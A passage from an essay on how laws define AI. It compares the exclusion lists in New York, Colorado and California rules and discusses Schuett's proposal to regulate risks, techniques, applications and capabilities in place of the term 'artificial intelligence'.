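|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets, databases | The tool supports or replaces someone's judgement, or materially affects people |
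| Colorado, high-risk AI systems (2024 act) | Calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, AI-enabled video games | The technology makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one |
| California, automated decisions in employment | Calculators, spreadsheets, word processors, map navigation | The technology makes a decision about an employment benefit |
| California, automated decisions under privacy law | Calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls | The technology replaces human decision-making |

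California's employment rules took effect in October 2025. Its privacy rules followed in January 2026 and gave businesses another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. Colorado's legislators postponed their act in 2025, before it took effect, so its list is better evidence of how lawmakers write laws than of how anyone has applied them.

The lists are easy to use. An office manager who has never heard of inference can look up "spreadsheet" and usually stop worrying. The lists also let lawmakers avoid unnecessary arguments. Colorado's list uses the phrase "artificial intelligence-enabled video games", which implies that a game can contain AI. It only keeps these games out of the high-risk category, so nobody in Colorado has to decide whether the ghosts in Pac-Man are AI.

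But the conditions in the last column bring back the hard cases. Suppose an employer keeps job applicants in a spreadsheet and adds a column that turns their experience and test results into a score. If managers rely on that score to choose whom to interview, the spreadsheet may no longer qualify for New York's list of excluded tools. Whether the law covers it then depends on whether the score comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. Under the city's rules, these terms apply only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights to improve accuracy. The spreadsheet is therefore outside the law if a manager chose every input and weight, but may be covered if a regression set the weights. As with Europe's lenders, two tables with identical numbers can be treated differently.

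### Regulating risks instead of AI

Some scholars think laws shouldn't depend on the term "artificial intelligence" at all. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), later revised in response to the EU's 2021 draft, sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not be too wide or too narrow for the law's purpose, and it should be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy for officials to apply, and able to survive technical change.

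Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last of these. They are too wide because they cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Some are also too narrow. A definition that requires AI to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car. Existing definitions are also imprecise because many compare machines with human intelligence, which is hard to define. Bender (2026) argues that, in discussions of AI more generally, definitions tend to fail for the same reason unless they focus on specific technologies.

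Schuett proposes that lawmakers first decide which risks they want to reduce and then identify what causes them. The causes may be technical approaches (how people made the system), applications (what they use it for) or capabilities (what it can do). A law could combine these and apply, for example, to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning." Schuett quotes the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who argue that we need rules against unsafe driving, not rules to decide whether a partly autonomous car is a robot.

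One objection is that courts routinely interpret vague words and could do the same with "AI". Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Leaving the definition to judges would also just pass the problem to them. This is persuasive up to a point, but judges have an advantage over legislators because they consider one actual system at a time.

Schuett also argued that the EU's 2021 draft already took the recommended approach. It listed techniques and high-risk uses, so the term "AI" itself was an "empty shell." That was a fair description of the draft, but the final Act dropped the list of techniques. The definition alone now has to establish which techniques count as AI, which has led to the dispute over scorecards. Schuett's argument is stronger as a criticism of the final Act than as a description of the draft.

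The substitutes also have problems, some of which Schuett concedes. Each of the three kinds is too narrow when used alone, and all except applications are also too wide. Schuett rates all three as precise, but that looks optimistic when we apply the suggested wording to cases in this field. The paper defines supervised learning as learning a function from labelled pairs of inputs and outputs, which again includes a fitted scorecard but excludes a credit manager's identical table. It defines "physical interaction" as using sensors to perceive the physical environment and effectors to manipulate it, which describes a thermostat. It defines "automated decision-making" as making decisions by technological means without human involvement, so people who disagree about whether a thermostat makes decisions will also disagree about whether it meets this definition.

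These problems matter less in a combined definition. A thermostat may interact with its surroundings, but no one uses it for law enforcement, so the law in Schuett's example would not cover it. Specifying a use excludes most of the absurd cases at once, which is hard to do with a general definition.

A threshold is still necessary. Krafft and colleagues point out that without a clear definition, the officials who carry out a new law don't know which systems it covers. That is as true of "high-risk system" as of "AI". The word "risk" doesn't supply a threshold by itself. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) observes that a common definition of a "risk-based" approach is hard to find because regulators use the term in so many industries. Regulators have to define, measure and rank risks, then decide which products to ban, which to watch closely and which to leave alone.

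People then have to answer a different kind of question. Someone who wants to prevent unfair lending can ask how many applicants a method affects, how often it misjudges them and whether they can appeal, and can find evidence about each. A law that covered all credit scorecards would have to define a scorecard instead of artificial intelligence.
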